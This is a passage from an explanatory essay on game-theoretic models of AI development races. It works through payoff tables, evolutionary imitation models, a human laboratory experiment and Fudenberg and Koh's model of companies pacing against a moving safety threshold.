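Even if the rival is certain to race, holding back can still make sense if two racers are more dangerous than one. To allow for this in Abraham and colleagues' game, let *c*₁ be the expected cost to each country if one races, and *c*₂ the cost if both do. As before, *A* is the payoff for coming first, *B* the payoff for coming second, and *x* the chance that a country comes first if it paces while its rival races. A country's expected payoffs become:

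| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country paces** | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c*₁ |
| **Country races** | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c*₁ | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c*₂ |

Racing still brings a gain of *g* = (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). Against a rival that paces, it also costs *c*₁. Against a rival that races, it costs only the difference, *c*₂ − *c*₁. Holding back against a racer therefore pays only when

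*c*₂ − *c*₁ > *g*.

The table shows several cases in which *g* is 20.

| Cost with one racer | Cost with two | Added by the second | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 30 | 30 | 0 | Do the same as the rival |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | Do the same as the rival |
| 30 | 55 | 25 | Pace, whatever the rival does |
| 10 | 35 | 25 | Do the opposite of the rival |

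When a country's rival is already racing, the risk of catastrophe restrains the country only to the extent that its own racing would add to that risk. An expected loss of 1,000 doesn't restrain it if its racing would add nothing to that loss, but an expected loss of 55 does if its racing accounts for 25 of it. When one racer brings an expected loss of 10 and two bring 35, the countries are in a game of *chicken*, in which each wants to be the only racer but would hold back if it were sure the other would race.

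Tan's exact cancellation holds only if a second racer adds no risk of catastrophe. If the second racer raised that risk by one percentage point, a loss above 2,000 would outweigh a gain of 20. If the increase were ten points, a loss above 200 would be enough.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* assumes that the first superintelligence would defeat or prevent any others, in which case a second racer adds no risk of catastrophe. In the discussion below the essay, its author accepts that if a loser's misaligned AI could also be fatal, mutual restraint could become the only equilibrium. That possibility seems more realistic for AI short of superintelligence, since several developers already have powerful systems in use at the same time.

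Suppose that each racer has the same chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the other:

| Chance from one racer | Chance from two | Added by the second |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 9 points |
| 50% | 75% | 25 points |
| 90% | 99% | 9 points |

If a catastrophe means a loss of 200 and *g* is 20, a country whose rival is racing does better to hold back only if doing so lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than ten percentage points. It does when each racer has a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, but not when the chance is 10 or 90 per cent. A country is deterred by the risk that its own racing would add, and that can fall as AI becomes more dangerous, even while the total risk rises. If a country believes its rival's AI alone will almost certainly cause a catastrophe, it will see little added risk in racing too.

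## Short races and long races in evolutionary game theory

The players so far have worked out their best replies, but real developers may simply copy whoever seems to be doing well. *Evolutionary game theory* studies populations that behave like this. John Maynard Smith and George Price founded the field in 1973 with an analysis of contests between animals, as Han recounts in *Evolutionary game theory* (2023). In biology, a strategy spreads because the animals that use it have more offspring, while among companies it spreads by imitation, which doesn't require anyone to understand the game.

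Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, apply this idea to AI. In their model, 100 developers race against each other in pairs, each with a fixed strategy. Now and then a developer compares its payoff with another's and may copy the other's strategy. If the other earned *d* more, the chance of copying is 1/(1 + *e*^(−*βd*)), where *e* is 2.718 and *β* sets how strongly the difference in payoff affects the choice. When *β* is 0.1, a developer has a 73 per cent chance of copying a rival that earned 10 more and a 27 per cent chance of copying one that earned 10 less. Developers also try strategies at random, but rarely enough that the population spends long periods with nearly everyone using the same one. The model calculates the share of time the population spends with each strategy.

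Imitation requires many races, as in a market where companies repeatedly compete to release the next product. It fits a single race to superintelligence less well, because nobody could copy the winner and try again.

### A race in rounds

The race is *W* steps long. In each round, a developer chooses between safe work, which costs *c* and moves it forward one step, and unsafe work, which costs nothing and moves it forward *s* steps. These correspond to pacing and racing. In every round the two developers also share a market worth *b*, in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish gets a prize, *B*, and they split it if they tie. (*B* and *c* had other meanings in Abraham and colleagues' game.)

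Han and colleagues mostly set *b* at 4, *c* at 1 and *s* at 1.5. A developer's earnings in one round are then:

| | Rival works safely | Rival works unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| **Works safely** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Works unsafely** | 2.4 | 2 |

Unsafe work can end in a setback that destroys everything the developer has earned, including the prize. A developer that always works unsafely has probability *p* of such a setback. An unsafe developer also risks discovery in each round. If discovered, it loses its share of the market for that round but stays in the race.

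Each developer's strategy is to always work safely, always work unsafely, or be *conditionally safe*, which means working safely in the first round and then copying the rival's previous move.

### Short races

A race is short when the prize per round, *B*/*W*, is much larger than the market, *b*. The market then hardly matters, and two boundaries on *p* describe the whole race.

The first boundary marks where developers as a group do better by working safely. Two safe developers split the prize after *W* rounds, so each earns *B*/2*W* per round. Two unsafe developers finish in *W*/*s* rounds, so each earns *s* times as much per round, but only with probability 1 − *p*. Mutual safety pays more when 1 is greater than *s*(1 − *p*), which means

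*p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

The second boundary marks where imitation favours safety. In a large population, that depends on which strategy earns more when half the developers use each, so it is the same test as risk dominance. A safe developer gets half the prize against another safe one and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe one and half against another unsafe one. That is three times as much in total, and it arrives *s* times as fast, but again only with probability 1 − *p*. Safety therefore spreads when 1 is greater than 3*s*(1 − *p*), or

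*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

When *s* is 1.5, the boundaries are at risks of 33 and 78 per cent. Han and colleagues call the range below 33 per cent the innovation zone, where developers earn most if all work unsafely, and unsafe work spreads. The range above 78 per cent is the compliance zone, where they earn most if all work safely, and safe work spreads. The range between is the dilemma zone, where they would earn more if all worked safely, but unsafe work spreads. For example, at a risk of 60 per cent, with a prize of 10,000 and a race of 100 steps, two safe developers earn 51 each per round and two unsafe ones earn 31 each. But a developer that works unsafely against a safe rival earns 61, while the rival earns 0.6.

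These zones match the games from earlier sections. The innovation zone is a deadlock. The dilemma zone is a prisoner's dilemma up to a risk of 67 per cent. Between 67 and 78 per cent, it is a coordination game in which racing is risk-dominant. Above 78 per cent, pacing is risk-dominant.

Conditional safety doesn't help in a short race, although a threat to race later could sustain restraint in Abraham and colleagues' repeated game. An unsafe developer gets half a step ahead in the first round. A conditionally safe rival then matches its speed but never catches up, and loses the whole prize. The risk of being caught doesn't deter unsafe work either, because a developer who is caught loses one round's share of a market that is tiny compared with the prize.

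The innovation zone depends on two choices Han and colleagues make. They measure society's interest by the developers' average payoff, so harm to anyone else doesn't count. They also average payoffs over the rounds a race lasts, which makes finishing early valuable in itself. If developers cared only about the total they won, the innovation zone would disappear and the dilemma zone would run from zero to 67 per cent risk.

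### Long races

In a very long race, the prize per round is close to zero, so nearly all of the developers' earnings come from the market. Two unsafe developers earn 2 each per round, and two safe ones earn 1 each. If nobody discovers unsafe work, two safe developers therefore do better than two unsafe ones only when the risk is above 50 per cent.

Safe behaviour can spread at much lower risks than that. A conditionally safe developer earns 1 per round against a safe rival. Against an unsafe rival, it switches to unsafe work after the first round and earns almost 2. An unsafe developer earns about 2 against either, but only with probability 1 − *p*. Conditional safety therefore spreads when 3 > 4(1 − *p*), or when the risk is above 25 per cent. Between 25 and 50 per cent, developers become more cautious than is good for them. At a risk of 40 per cent, for instance, they earn 1 from working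 safely but would earn an average of 1.2 if they both worked unsafely.

Monitoring increases the excess caution at low risk. If an unsafe developer has a 50 per cent chance of being caught in each round, always working safely has the advantage over always working unsafely at any level of risk, even though developers would do better if they all worked unsafely up to a risk of 33 per cent. Han and colleagues conclude that when the risk in a long race is this low, a regulator should encourage risk-taking and could do so by monitoring less.

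That recommendation is surprising, and it rests on weak assumptions. In their payoffs, a conditionally safe developer that loses to an unsafe one never suffers a setback, even though it has worked unsafely for nearly the whole race. When they let a setback destroy the rival's earnings as well, the 25 per cent boundary rises to 50 per cent and the excess caution disappears. It also disappears if each setback harms the public as much as the developer, because society would then prefer safety above a risk of 25 per cent, exactly where conditional safety starts to spread.

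### What rising capability does

As AI improves, fewer steps remain before the prize. Han and colleagues compare separate races of different lengths, but if two developers are level, the rest of their race is much like a new, shorter one. If the prize is 10,000 and the market is worth 4 per round, the prize per round equals the market's value per round when 2,500 steps remain.

Suppose the risk of a setback stays at 60 per cent. With a million steps to go, safe work is best for everyone, and it spreads. With 2,500 to go, safe work is still best for everyone, but unsafe work spreads instead, because the prize is now close enough to be worth more than a steady income.

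The risk will probably change too. The table shows a race in which the risk rises as the finish gets closer, assuming that nobody detects unsafe work. The third column gives the risk above which conditional safety displaces unsafe work.

| Steps left | Safety pays best above | Safety spreads above | Risk | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 25% | 10% | Unsafe work pays best and spreads |
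| 100,000 | 49% | 28% | 35% | Too much caution |
| 10,000 | 45% | 44% | 40% | Unsafe work pays best and spreads |
| 2,500 | 40% | 62% | 50% | Too little caution |
| 1,000 | 37% | 70% | 65% | Too little caution |
| 100 | 34% | 77% | 85% | Safe work pays best and spreads |

The risk values are invented, but the two boundaries follow from the model. They cross when about 9,000 steps remain. Imitation can make developers too careful before that point and too reckless after it. A regulator that drew its lessons from the early race would therefore relax its rules just as developers began to need them. Rising danger makes safe work spread again only once an unsafe developer's chance of ruin exceeds three in four. Even then, a population of unsafe developers could stay unsafe for some time, because the first to change would lose to all the others.

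A slower rise in risk, or a rise in the speed gained by unsafe work, would leave the race in the dilemma zone until the end. If that speed doubled from 1.5 to 3, the short-race boundaries would move from 33 and 78 per cent to 67 and 89 per cent, and a race with an 80 per cent risk would move from the compliance zone back into the dilemma zone.

When a race becomes short depends on the size of the prize relative to the market. If the prize alone grew tenfold, the prize per round would equal the market with 25,000 steps left instead of 2,500, but if the market grew tenfold too, the threshold would stay at 2,500. We therefore can't tell from calendar time alone whether today's race is short. Han wrote in 2023 that AI able to do everything humans can would probably take a very long time, while the AI Futures Project's latest forecasts are far shorter. But AI companies earn far more from their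 current products than they did in 2023, which makes the race longer in the model's sense.

### When a disaster costs more than the winnings

Once a race is short, the size of the prize has no further effect, and *B* appears in neither boundary. An unsafe developer that suffers a setback loses only what it has won. Doubling the prize therefore doubles both the developer's potential gain and its potential loss, so the balance between them stays the same.

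Han and colleagues also consider a shared setback, in which the safe rival loses some or all of its earnings too. This leaves the short-race boundaries unchanged, because a safe developer that has lost the race has hardly any earnings left to lose.

A real catastrophe could take far more than the winnings. Suppose that a setback also costs each of the two developers an additional amount, whichever of them caused it, and that two unsafe developers are no more likely to cause one than a single unsafe developer is. With *s* at 1.5, the short-race boundaries become:

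| Additional loss to each developer | Safety pays best above | Safety spreads above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 78% |
| As large as the prize | 11% | 47% |
| Ten times the prize | 1.6% | 10% |

With this change, it matters again which stake grows faster. If the prize and the loss double together, the boundaries stay where they are. If the loss grows faster, both boundaries fall and a given risk is more likely to make developers careful. If the prize grows faster, both boundaries rise. But the dilemma zone never closes. When the loss is ten times the prize, developers should all work safely once the risk passes 1.6 per cent, but imitation leads them to do so only once the risk is about six times as high.

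### More developers, unequal connections and incentives

Adding developers makes a short race worse, because safety then spreads only at higher levels of risk. With *N* developers in each race, the first boundary is still 1 − 1/*s*, but the second becomes 1 − 1/(*N* × *H* × *s*), where *H* is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/*N*. When *s* is 1.5, safety spreads above a risk of 78 per cent with two developers, 88 per cent with three and 94 per cent with five. A larger group is more likely to include someone who works unsafely and takes the prize from all the others.

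Connections between developers can offset some of this. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) models developers who race only against their neighbours in a network. Arranging them in a regular grid makes little difference. If a few developers have many more connections than the rest, unsafe work becomes less common in short races, and making the best-connected developers always work safely reduces it further. But this benefit almost disappears when each developer's payoff is divided by its number of connections, because it comes largely from well-connected developers entering more races, earning more in total and so attracting more imitators. It is also unclear whether results from a network of a thousand developers apply to a frontier with a handful of companies.

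Developers can also punish or reward each other. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), a safe developer can slow down an unsafe rival, for example by reporting it or refusing to share knowledge, but doing so also slows the safe developer. Punishment reduces unsafe work in the dilemma zone even when it slows the punisher as much as the rival. When the risk is low, punishment that slows the rival a lot and the punisher only a little can also suppress unsafe work that would have left everyone better off. Rewarding safe rivals avoids that problem but is usually less effective, because safe developers who accept rewards without giving any do better than those who give them.

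A pledge could restrict punishment to the cases that need it. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) let developers promise each other to work safely, with punishment only for those who break the promise. A developer who is willing to promise works unsafely against anyone who refuses, so refusing brings no advantage in the race. At a risk of 60 per cent in the short race above, two developers who promise earn 51 each per round, less the cost of the agreement, while one who refuses earns 31. At a risk of 10 per cent, refusing earns more, and unsafe work spreads unpunished.

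The arrangement still needs effective punishment. In one case, punishment cuts a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7, so the punisher overtakes the cheat and wins. If punishing stops the punisher completely, the cheat still wins, and some cheats survive in the population.

### People in the same race

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested a version of the short race on people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people through the online platform Prolific, and 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time, and 27 failed a test on the rules. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people, whose average age was 28.5. About 44 per cent were South African and 11 per cent Polish.

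Each person played one race against an anonymous opponent, both acting as companies. The steps and the earnings per round were the same as in the model when *s* is 1.5. The race had no finishing line and lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split them. Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback, which destroyed all of that player's earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had worked unsafely, multiplied by the maximum chance, which was 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

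Unsafe work didn't shorten these races, so for players who are always safe or always unsafe, the first boundary is the 13 per cent worked out earlier and the second is 66 per cent. Each of the three maximum risks therefore falls in a different zone. The table uses results from *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) to compare the choices people made from the second round onwards with the predictions of an evolutionary model of the experiment.

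| Maximum risk | People | Each earns if both always safe | Each earns if both always unsafe | Predicted unsafe choices | Actual unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 59 | 61 | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 59 | 27 | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 59 | 7 | 2% | 56% |

The sharp drop in unsafe work at high risk didn't happen. Two planned tests found no effect. One compared the 60 and 90 per cent groups, and the other measured each person's attitude to risk by a choice between six gambles. The evolutionary model fits the results best when copying is close to random, with *β* at 0.01. At that value, a player has only a 62 per cent chance of copying someone who earned 50 more.

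People in the 10 per cent group chose unsafe work more often than those in the other two groups. However, the researchers added that group after seeing the first results, and 69 per cent of its members were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent group. The differences were no longer statistically significant after adjustment for nationality, sex, age and attitude to risk.

Working unsafely could be a sensible choice even when the maximum risk was 90 per cent. In a nine-round race against someone who always works safely, a player who works unsafely just once wins by half a step and has only a 10 per cent chance of a setback. That player can expect about 99 units, compared with 59 from working safely throughout. But the benefit of one unsafe round doesn't explain why people chose unsafe work more than half the time.

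The effect of falling behind, which an earlier section described as fragile, is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. Each extra step of lead was associated with 26 per cent lower odds of unsafe work after a round in which both players had worked safely. After a round in which the player had worked unsafely, the same analysis implies that each extra step was associated with about 20 per cent higher odds. Cause and effect are hard to separate, because players who often work unsafely tend to get ahead.

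The stronger link with the opponent's last move is uncertain too. In one of the simpler analyses, the odds of unsafe work were 2.3 times as high after the opponent had worked unsafely. But players in the same pair influence each other from the start, so some pairs are less safe than others throughout. In an analysis planned in advance that allowed for this, the association was much weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.057, where *p* measures how easily chance could produce a result).

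In this laboratory game, raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent while holding the other incentives fixed cut the value of mutual unsafe work by three quarters but left behaviour unchanged. This is a reason to doubt that companies would automatically slow down as AI became more dangerous, but a weak one, because the players were individuals competing for £2, not boards or governments with time to take advice. The players also risked only their own winnings, so the experiment didn't test how people would treat a catastrophe that hurt everyone. Every player had a rival, so we can't tell how much of the unsafe work was due to competition.

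AI systems aren't a reliable substitute for human players. Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the same two-player race. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56 per cent for people. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, at 54 per cent, but its individual games followed different patterns from people's. The researchers sorted all the games into 11 common patterns and found that people used all 11, while Claude Opus 5 used only two. They also tested whether a smaller, older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time.

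## Racing or pacing when rivals can adjust their speed

Developers in the evolutionary models follow one rule for a whole race, but real companies can slow down for six months, watch their rivals and then speed up again. Fudenberg and Koh study this kind of race in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which they wrote soon after Amodei proposed pacing the frontier. In their model, two companies choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, while safety work also advances.

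### A safety threshold that moves

A company's speed ranges from 0 (a complete pause) to 1 (full speed). One unit of capability is what a company gains in a year at full speed. The safety threshold, the highest capability that current safety knowledge can handle, rises by *g* units a year, where *g* is between 0 and 1. If *g* is 0.5, safety work needs a year to catch up with six months of full-speed development.

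There is no danger while the more advanced company is at or below the threshold. Above it, a catastrophe can happen at any time, and the hazard stays the same or rises as the company moves further past the threshold. A catastrophe permanently ends both companies' profits, whichever caused it. Pausing doesn't remove the danger immediately, because the existing systems are still too capable for current safety knowledge. The model has state hazard but no step hazard, in the terms of Gan's hazard equation.

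A company's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. Suppose α is 10 per cent and β is 6 per cent. Each company's profits then grow by 4 per cent a year if both race, and by 2 per cent if both advance at half speed.

Fudenberg and Koh concentrate on two strategies. A company that follows the *racing* strategy goes at full speed whatever happens. Under the *pacing* strategy, what a company does depends on its position:

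- A company that is behind races until it catches up.
- A leader chooses how far above the threshold to go, then holds back until its rival draws level. If holding back would cost too much, it races on.
- Companies that are level race up to the threshold and then advance at the threshold's own speed. If they are already above it, they pause until it reaches them, unless they are too far above.

### What both companies would prefer

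In the simplest case, the hazard is the same at every distance above the threshold. With *g* at 0.5, two companies that start on the threshold can both pace, advancing with the threshold for 2 per cent growth and no danger, or both race, for 4 per cent growth and a constant risk of losing everything. Racing adds 2 percentage points of growth, so both companies prefer joint pacing once the hazard is above 2 per cent a year.

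At a discount rate of 10 per cent, joint pacing is worth 12.5 times a company's current annual profit. Joint racing is worth more than that at a hazard of 1 per cent (14.3 times) and less at 3 per cent (11.1 times). The size of the profits doesn't affect this comparison, just as the size of the prize made no difference in Han and colleagues' short races.

This only compares two futures that the companies would share. It doesn't show that either company would slow down alone, or that it would keep to the agreed pace after joint pacing began.

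### Three levels of danger

To answer that, Fudenberg and Koh look for *Markov perfect equilibria*. In these, each company's speed depends only on the current positions of the two companies and the threshold, and neither company could gain by changing its strategy from any position. There are two cutoffs:

| Hazard | In the example | Strategies that are equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 2% a year | Racing only |
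| From (1 − *g*)(α − β) to (1 − *g*)α | 2 to 5% | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 5% | Pacing only |

The lower cutoff is the point where both companies prefer joint pacing to a joint race. A company that races alone from the threshold always does at least as well as it would in a joint race, because it faces the same danger, which its own systems set at the frontier, and its rival is no further along. So no company will keep to a pacing arrangement that is worth less to it than a joint race.

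The upper cutoff comes from a different comparison. Suppose a company has a small lead, is exactly on the threshold, and has a rival that will race whatever happens. If the leader slows to the threshold's speed, it gives up 5 percentage points of growth in its profits but avoids the hazard until the rival catches up. When the hazard is above 5 per cent, even this temporary safety is worth the lost growth, so racing in every situation can't be an equilibrium.

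Between the cutoffs, the companies are in a coordination game. Each prefers that both pace, but neither can bring that about just by slowing down. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader faces a rival that always races. If the leader slows down until the rival catches up, it earns about 1.5 per cent less than if it had raced throughout. If the rival were willing to pace after catching up, the leader would earn more by slowing down than by racing throughout.

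The label "pacing only" slightly overstates the result for the top region. It means that, of these two strategies, only pacing is an equilibrium. If two companies are exactly level and one is certain to race, the other can't reduce the danger at all by slowing down, much as in Tan's model. For cases where companies may also use threats and promises based on past behaviour, Fudenberg and Koh derive a maximum probability of catastrophe by any given date, which holds in every such equilibrium if the discount rate is above α and *g* is above 0.5.

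Threats are less effective here than in Abraham and colleagues' repeated game, where a grim trigger could sustain restraint even in what would otherwise be a prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh find that, as long as the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, threatening to race forever can sustain permanent pacing only if both companies already prefer joint pacing to joint racing. So in the example, no threat can keep companies pacing permanently at a hazard of 1 per cent.

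Some agreements between companies wouldn't make the world safer. If two companies are patient enough, there is an equilibrium in which they take turns racing. Both earn more than they would by pacing, because each has periods of high profit while its rival waits, but the racing risks catastrophe.

### How the two stakes move the cutoffs

The model compares the danger and the prize as yearly rates. The danger is the chance of losing everything, and the prize is the growth in profits that a company would give up by slowing down. The table shows the cutoffs for several values of profit growth, with *g* still at 0.5.

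| Gain from own progress (α) | Loss from rival's progress (β) | Joint growth at full speed | Pacing possible above | Always racing fails above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 4% | 2% | 5% |
| 20% | 12% | 8% | 4% | 10% |
| 14% | 10% | 4% | 2% | 7% |
| 10% | 9% | 1% | 0.5% | 5% |

If all the commercial stakes double, the hazard must also double to keep the companies' incentives the same. In the third row, joint progress is worth no more than before, but being ahead of the rival is worth more. The companies' shared interest is unchanged, yet racing can sustain itself up to a hazard of 7 per cent instead of 5. A larger first-mover advantage therefore widens the range of hazards in which both companies would rather pace but may still end up racing.

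A company will also give up a larger lead as the danger rises. Suppose a leader is on the threshold and its rival will pace once it catches up. At a hazard of 2.5 per cent and a discount rate of 10 per cent, the formulas imply that the leader will let its rival catch up only if the lead is smaller than about 1.1 years of full-speed progress. The limit rises to 2.4 years at a hazard of 3 per cent and 6 years at 4 per cent. Above 5 per cent, the leader would give up a lead of any size.

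### Too far above the threshold to stop

Companies that are well above the threshold may not pause, even if they would have paced had they started at the threshold. During a pause, profits stop growing and the danger continues. The benefit comes only when the threshold catches up, and the companies may not survive that long. The table shows the longest pause that two companies that are level with each other would choose over racing forever, again with a constant hazard, *g* at 0.5 and a discount rate of 10 per cent.

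| Hazard above the threshold | Longest pause worth making | Distance above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | None | 0 units |
| 3% | 2.6 years | 1.3 units |
| 5% | 5.9 years | 2.9 units |
| 20% | 9.6 years | 4.8 units |
| 100% (a 63% chance within a year) | 5.3 years | 2.6 units |

At first, a higher hazard makes the companies willing to wait longer, because reaching safety is worth more. But if the hazard is high enough, a pause is no longer worthwhile to them. At a hazard of 100 per cent, they would almost certainly not survive a wait of six years, so they take the faster growth while it lasts, even though racing on makes catastrophe certain in the end.

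This limits how long companies can wait before pausing. At a hazard of 3 per cent, two companies that leave the threshold together at full speed are 1.3 units above it after about two years and seven months. If they keep racing beyond that point, neither will want to join a pause.

In their other model, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that the danger comes from developing the technology and disappears when everyone stops. A joint stop therefore works immediately, however advanced the systems are, and there is no such point of no return. The two models become more similar if companies can withdraw their most dangerous systems, which would lower the frontier at once.

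### Faster safety work and more patient companies

Faster safety work makes pacing easier to sustain, since companies that keep to the threshold give up less growth. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.75 in the original example, the two cutoffs halve, to 1 and 2.5 per cent. When the hazard rises with distance, faster safety work also makes racing less dangerous, because racers move away from the threshold more slowly, which weakens the case for pacing. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the smaller loss of growth matters more, and that faster safety work never makes pacing harder to sustain.

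Racing can still be an equilibrium, though. Suppose the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with distance from the threshold. If *g* is almost 1, racers stay close to the threshold for a long time and face little danger. With a discount rate of 10 per cent, always racing remains an equilibrium whenever the hazard rises by less than about 0.6 percentage points per unit of distance, even if safety work is almost as fast as development.

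Patience matters only if the hazard rises. If the hazard is constant, every year of racing is equally dangerous, so the discount rate drops out of both cutoffs. If the hazard grows during a race, the greatest danger comes later, and an impatient company gives it little weight. Fudenberg and Koh capture this with an *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would make racing worth as much as it is under the rising one. The table shows the effective hazard for companies that start on the threshold, with *g* at 0.5 and a hazard that rises by 1 percentage point per unit of distance.

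| Discount rate | Effective hazard | Strategies that are equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.3% | Pacing only |
| 10% | 3.9% | Racing and pacing |
| 30% | 1.7% | Racing only |

The physical danger is the same in all three rows. A discount rate of 30 per cent is high for a company but close to the average that experiments find for individuals. A company that feared running out of money within a few years might act as if its rate were that high.

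### Models that rivals can't see

So far, each company has seen its rival's progress immediately. Another version of the game adds a delay between developing a model and deploying it. Until a model is deployed, the rival can't see it, and it brings in no profit and poses no danger.

A company that breaks a pacing arrangement can now race unobserved for the length of the delay. With *g* at 0.5 and a delay of one year, it builds a lead of half a unit before its rival can react. The rival then races too but never closes the gap.

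Pacing fails below the lower cutoff however short the delay is, and can survive any delay above the upper cutoff. Between the two, it survives only if the delay is short enough. With constant hazard and a discount rate of 10 per cent, the longest delay it can survive is about 2.2 years at a hazard of 2.5 per cent and 4.8 years at 3 per cent. These limits are long because profits grow slowly in the example. If profit growth, the hazard and the discount rate were all ten times as high, the limits would be a tenth as long, or about 2.7 and 5.8 months. For companies whose revenue multiplies within a year, a few months of secrecy could therefore be enough to make pacing fail.

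For this version, Fudenberg and Koh use a weaker test of equilibrium, which doesn't require that a company would really carry out its threats. Under it, mutual racing is an equilibrium at every hazard and delay, so openness can make pacing possible but can't guarantee that companies choose it.

As a remedy, they suggest that companies commit to revealing internal progress, for example through outside evaluators who work inside the company, as METR's staff did at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei's second essay on pacing lists embedded evaluators with employee-like access among its principles for legislation. Faster information doesn't always help, however. In *Racing to Ruin*, where a company that stops can't restart, faster information also means that a company loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped first.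 When trust between the companies is moderate, faster detection can destroy an equilibrium in which both stop early, and restore it only once detection becomes very fast.

The assumption that hidden models are harmless probably makes secrecy look less dangerous than it is. A company could lose control of a model it uses only for its own research, so a secret race could expose both companies to a danger that only one of them knew about.

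### What the model leaves out

In the model, safety work advances at a fixed speed whatever the companies do. But a company that slows down could move researchers and chips to safety. In Gan's model of competing companies, quadrupling the share of computing power that goes to safety makes safety learning 1.5 times as fast. Raising *g* by the same factor, from 0.5 to 0.75, halved both cutoffs. However, if more capable AI speeds up safety research, pacing could slow the threshold too, which would weaken the case for pacing.

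The companies also know exactly where the threshold is and how fast it moves. Gan points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) that nobody has measured how productive safety research is. Gan considers a regulator that promises to keep the monthly hazard below a ceiling without delaying any stage of development by more than a year. In the illustrative scenario, safety research has to cut the final system's hazard by a factor of 57. That would take more than 17 months even if all computing power went to safety, and development can last at most 30 months. If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can meet both limits. Companies trying to follow a threshold would face the same uncertainty, and in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, most of the cooperation broke down when participants didn't know where the threshold was.

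The cutoffs for two companies may also be too optimistic when there are more rivals. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that dividing an industry among more companies shifts its resources from safety towards speed.

By contrast, the assumption that a catastrophe costs companies only their profits makes pacing look harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh note that it would be easier if companies also cared about harm to everyone else. If a catastrophe cost each company, on top of its lost profits, 12.5 times its annual profit at the time, which is the value of joint pacing in the example, both would prefer joint pacing above a hazard of 1 per cent instead of 2 per cent. If the additional cost were nine times that amount, the threshold would fall to 0.2 per cent.

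### When waiting brings knowledge

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 draft by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models two states that can't change how fast they learn but decide in each period whether to deploy a technology or wait until they understand it better.

Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and some chance of moving up a level every period. Below the top level, a state that deploys the most powerful version it can build has the best chance of winning, but also the highest risk of a disaster that harms both states. A state at the middle level can instead choose a weaker version that it understands better. At the top level, the technology is safe and brings victory. Waiting therefore makes a state's own deployment safer, but its rival may reach the top level first, and losing is bad, though never as bad as a disaster.

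In this model, making a technology safer can increase the total danger. One example has two mildly hostile states, one a level ahead of the other. If the most powerful version of the technology has less than about a 17 per cent chance of causing disaster, both states deploy it immediately. If the chance is above about 20 per cent, there is an equilibrium in which both wait, and they deploy the weaker version only if the laggard catches up. By the model's formulas, a 16 per cent risk from each full deployment leads to a 17 per cent chance that the race ends in disaster. A 21 per cent risk leads to a chance of only about 4 per cent, if the states settle on the safest equilibrium. Safety research that lowered the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would then make disaster more than four times as likely. Lowering it further would reduce the danger, because the states would already be taking the greatest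 risk they could.

This is consistent with Fudenberg and Koh's finding that faster safety work favours pacing, because the two results concern different improvements. Raising the safety threshold faster allows companies to advance further without any danger. Making systems *above* the threshold less dangerous weakens their incentive to pace. In the earlier example, cutting the hazard there from 3 to 1.5 per cent would move the companies from a region where they might pace permanently to one where they wouldn't. Both models therefore suggest that partial safety measures can backfire when their main effect is to make reckless development less dangerous.

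The models differ more over the player that is behind. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a follower races to catch up but adds no danger, because danger depends only on the most advanced technology. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard can also cause the disaster. If it is very hostile and has a realistic chance of winning, it gambles on technology it barely understands. In that case, total danger falls if it catches up, because it can then deploy equally powerful technology more safely. A leader therefore has reason to worry about a desperate rival as well as a fast one.

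## How competition among companies sets the speed

Fudenberg and Koh work out when two companies can keep to a safe pace. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan asks how much faster competing companies develop AI than they would if they chose their speed together.

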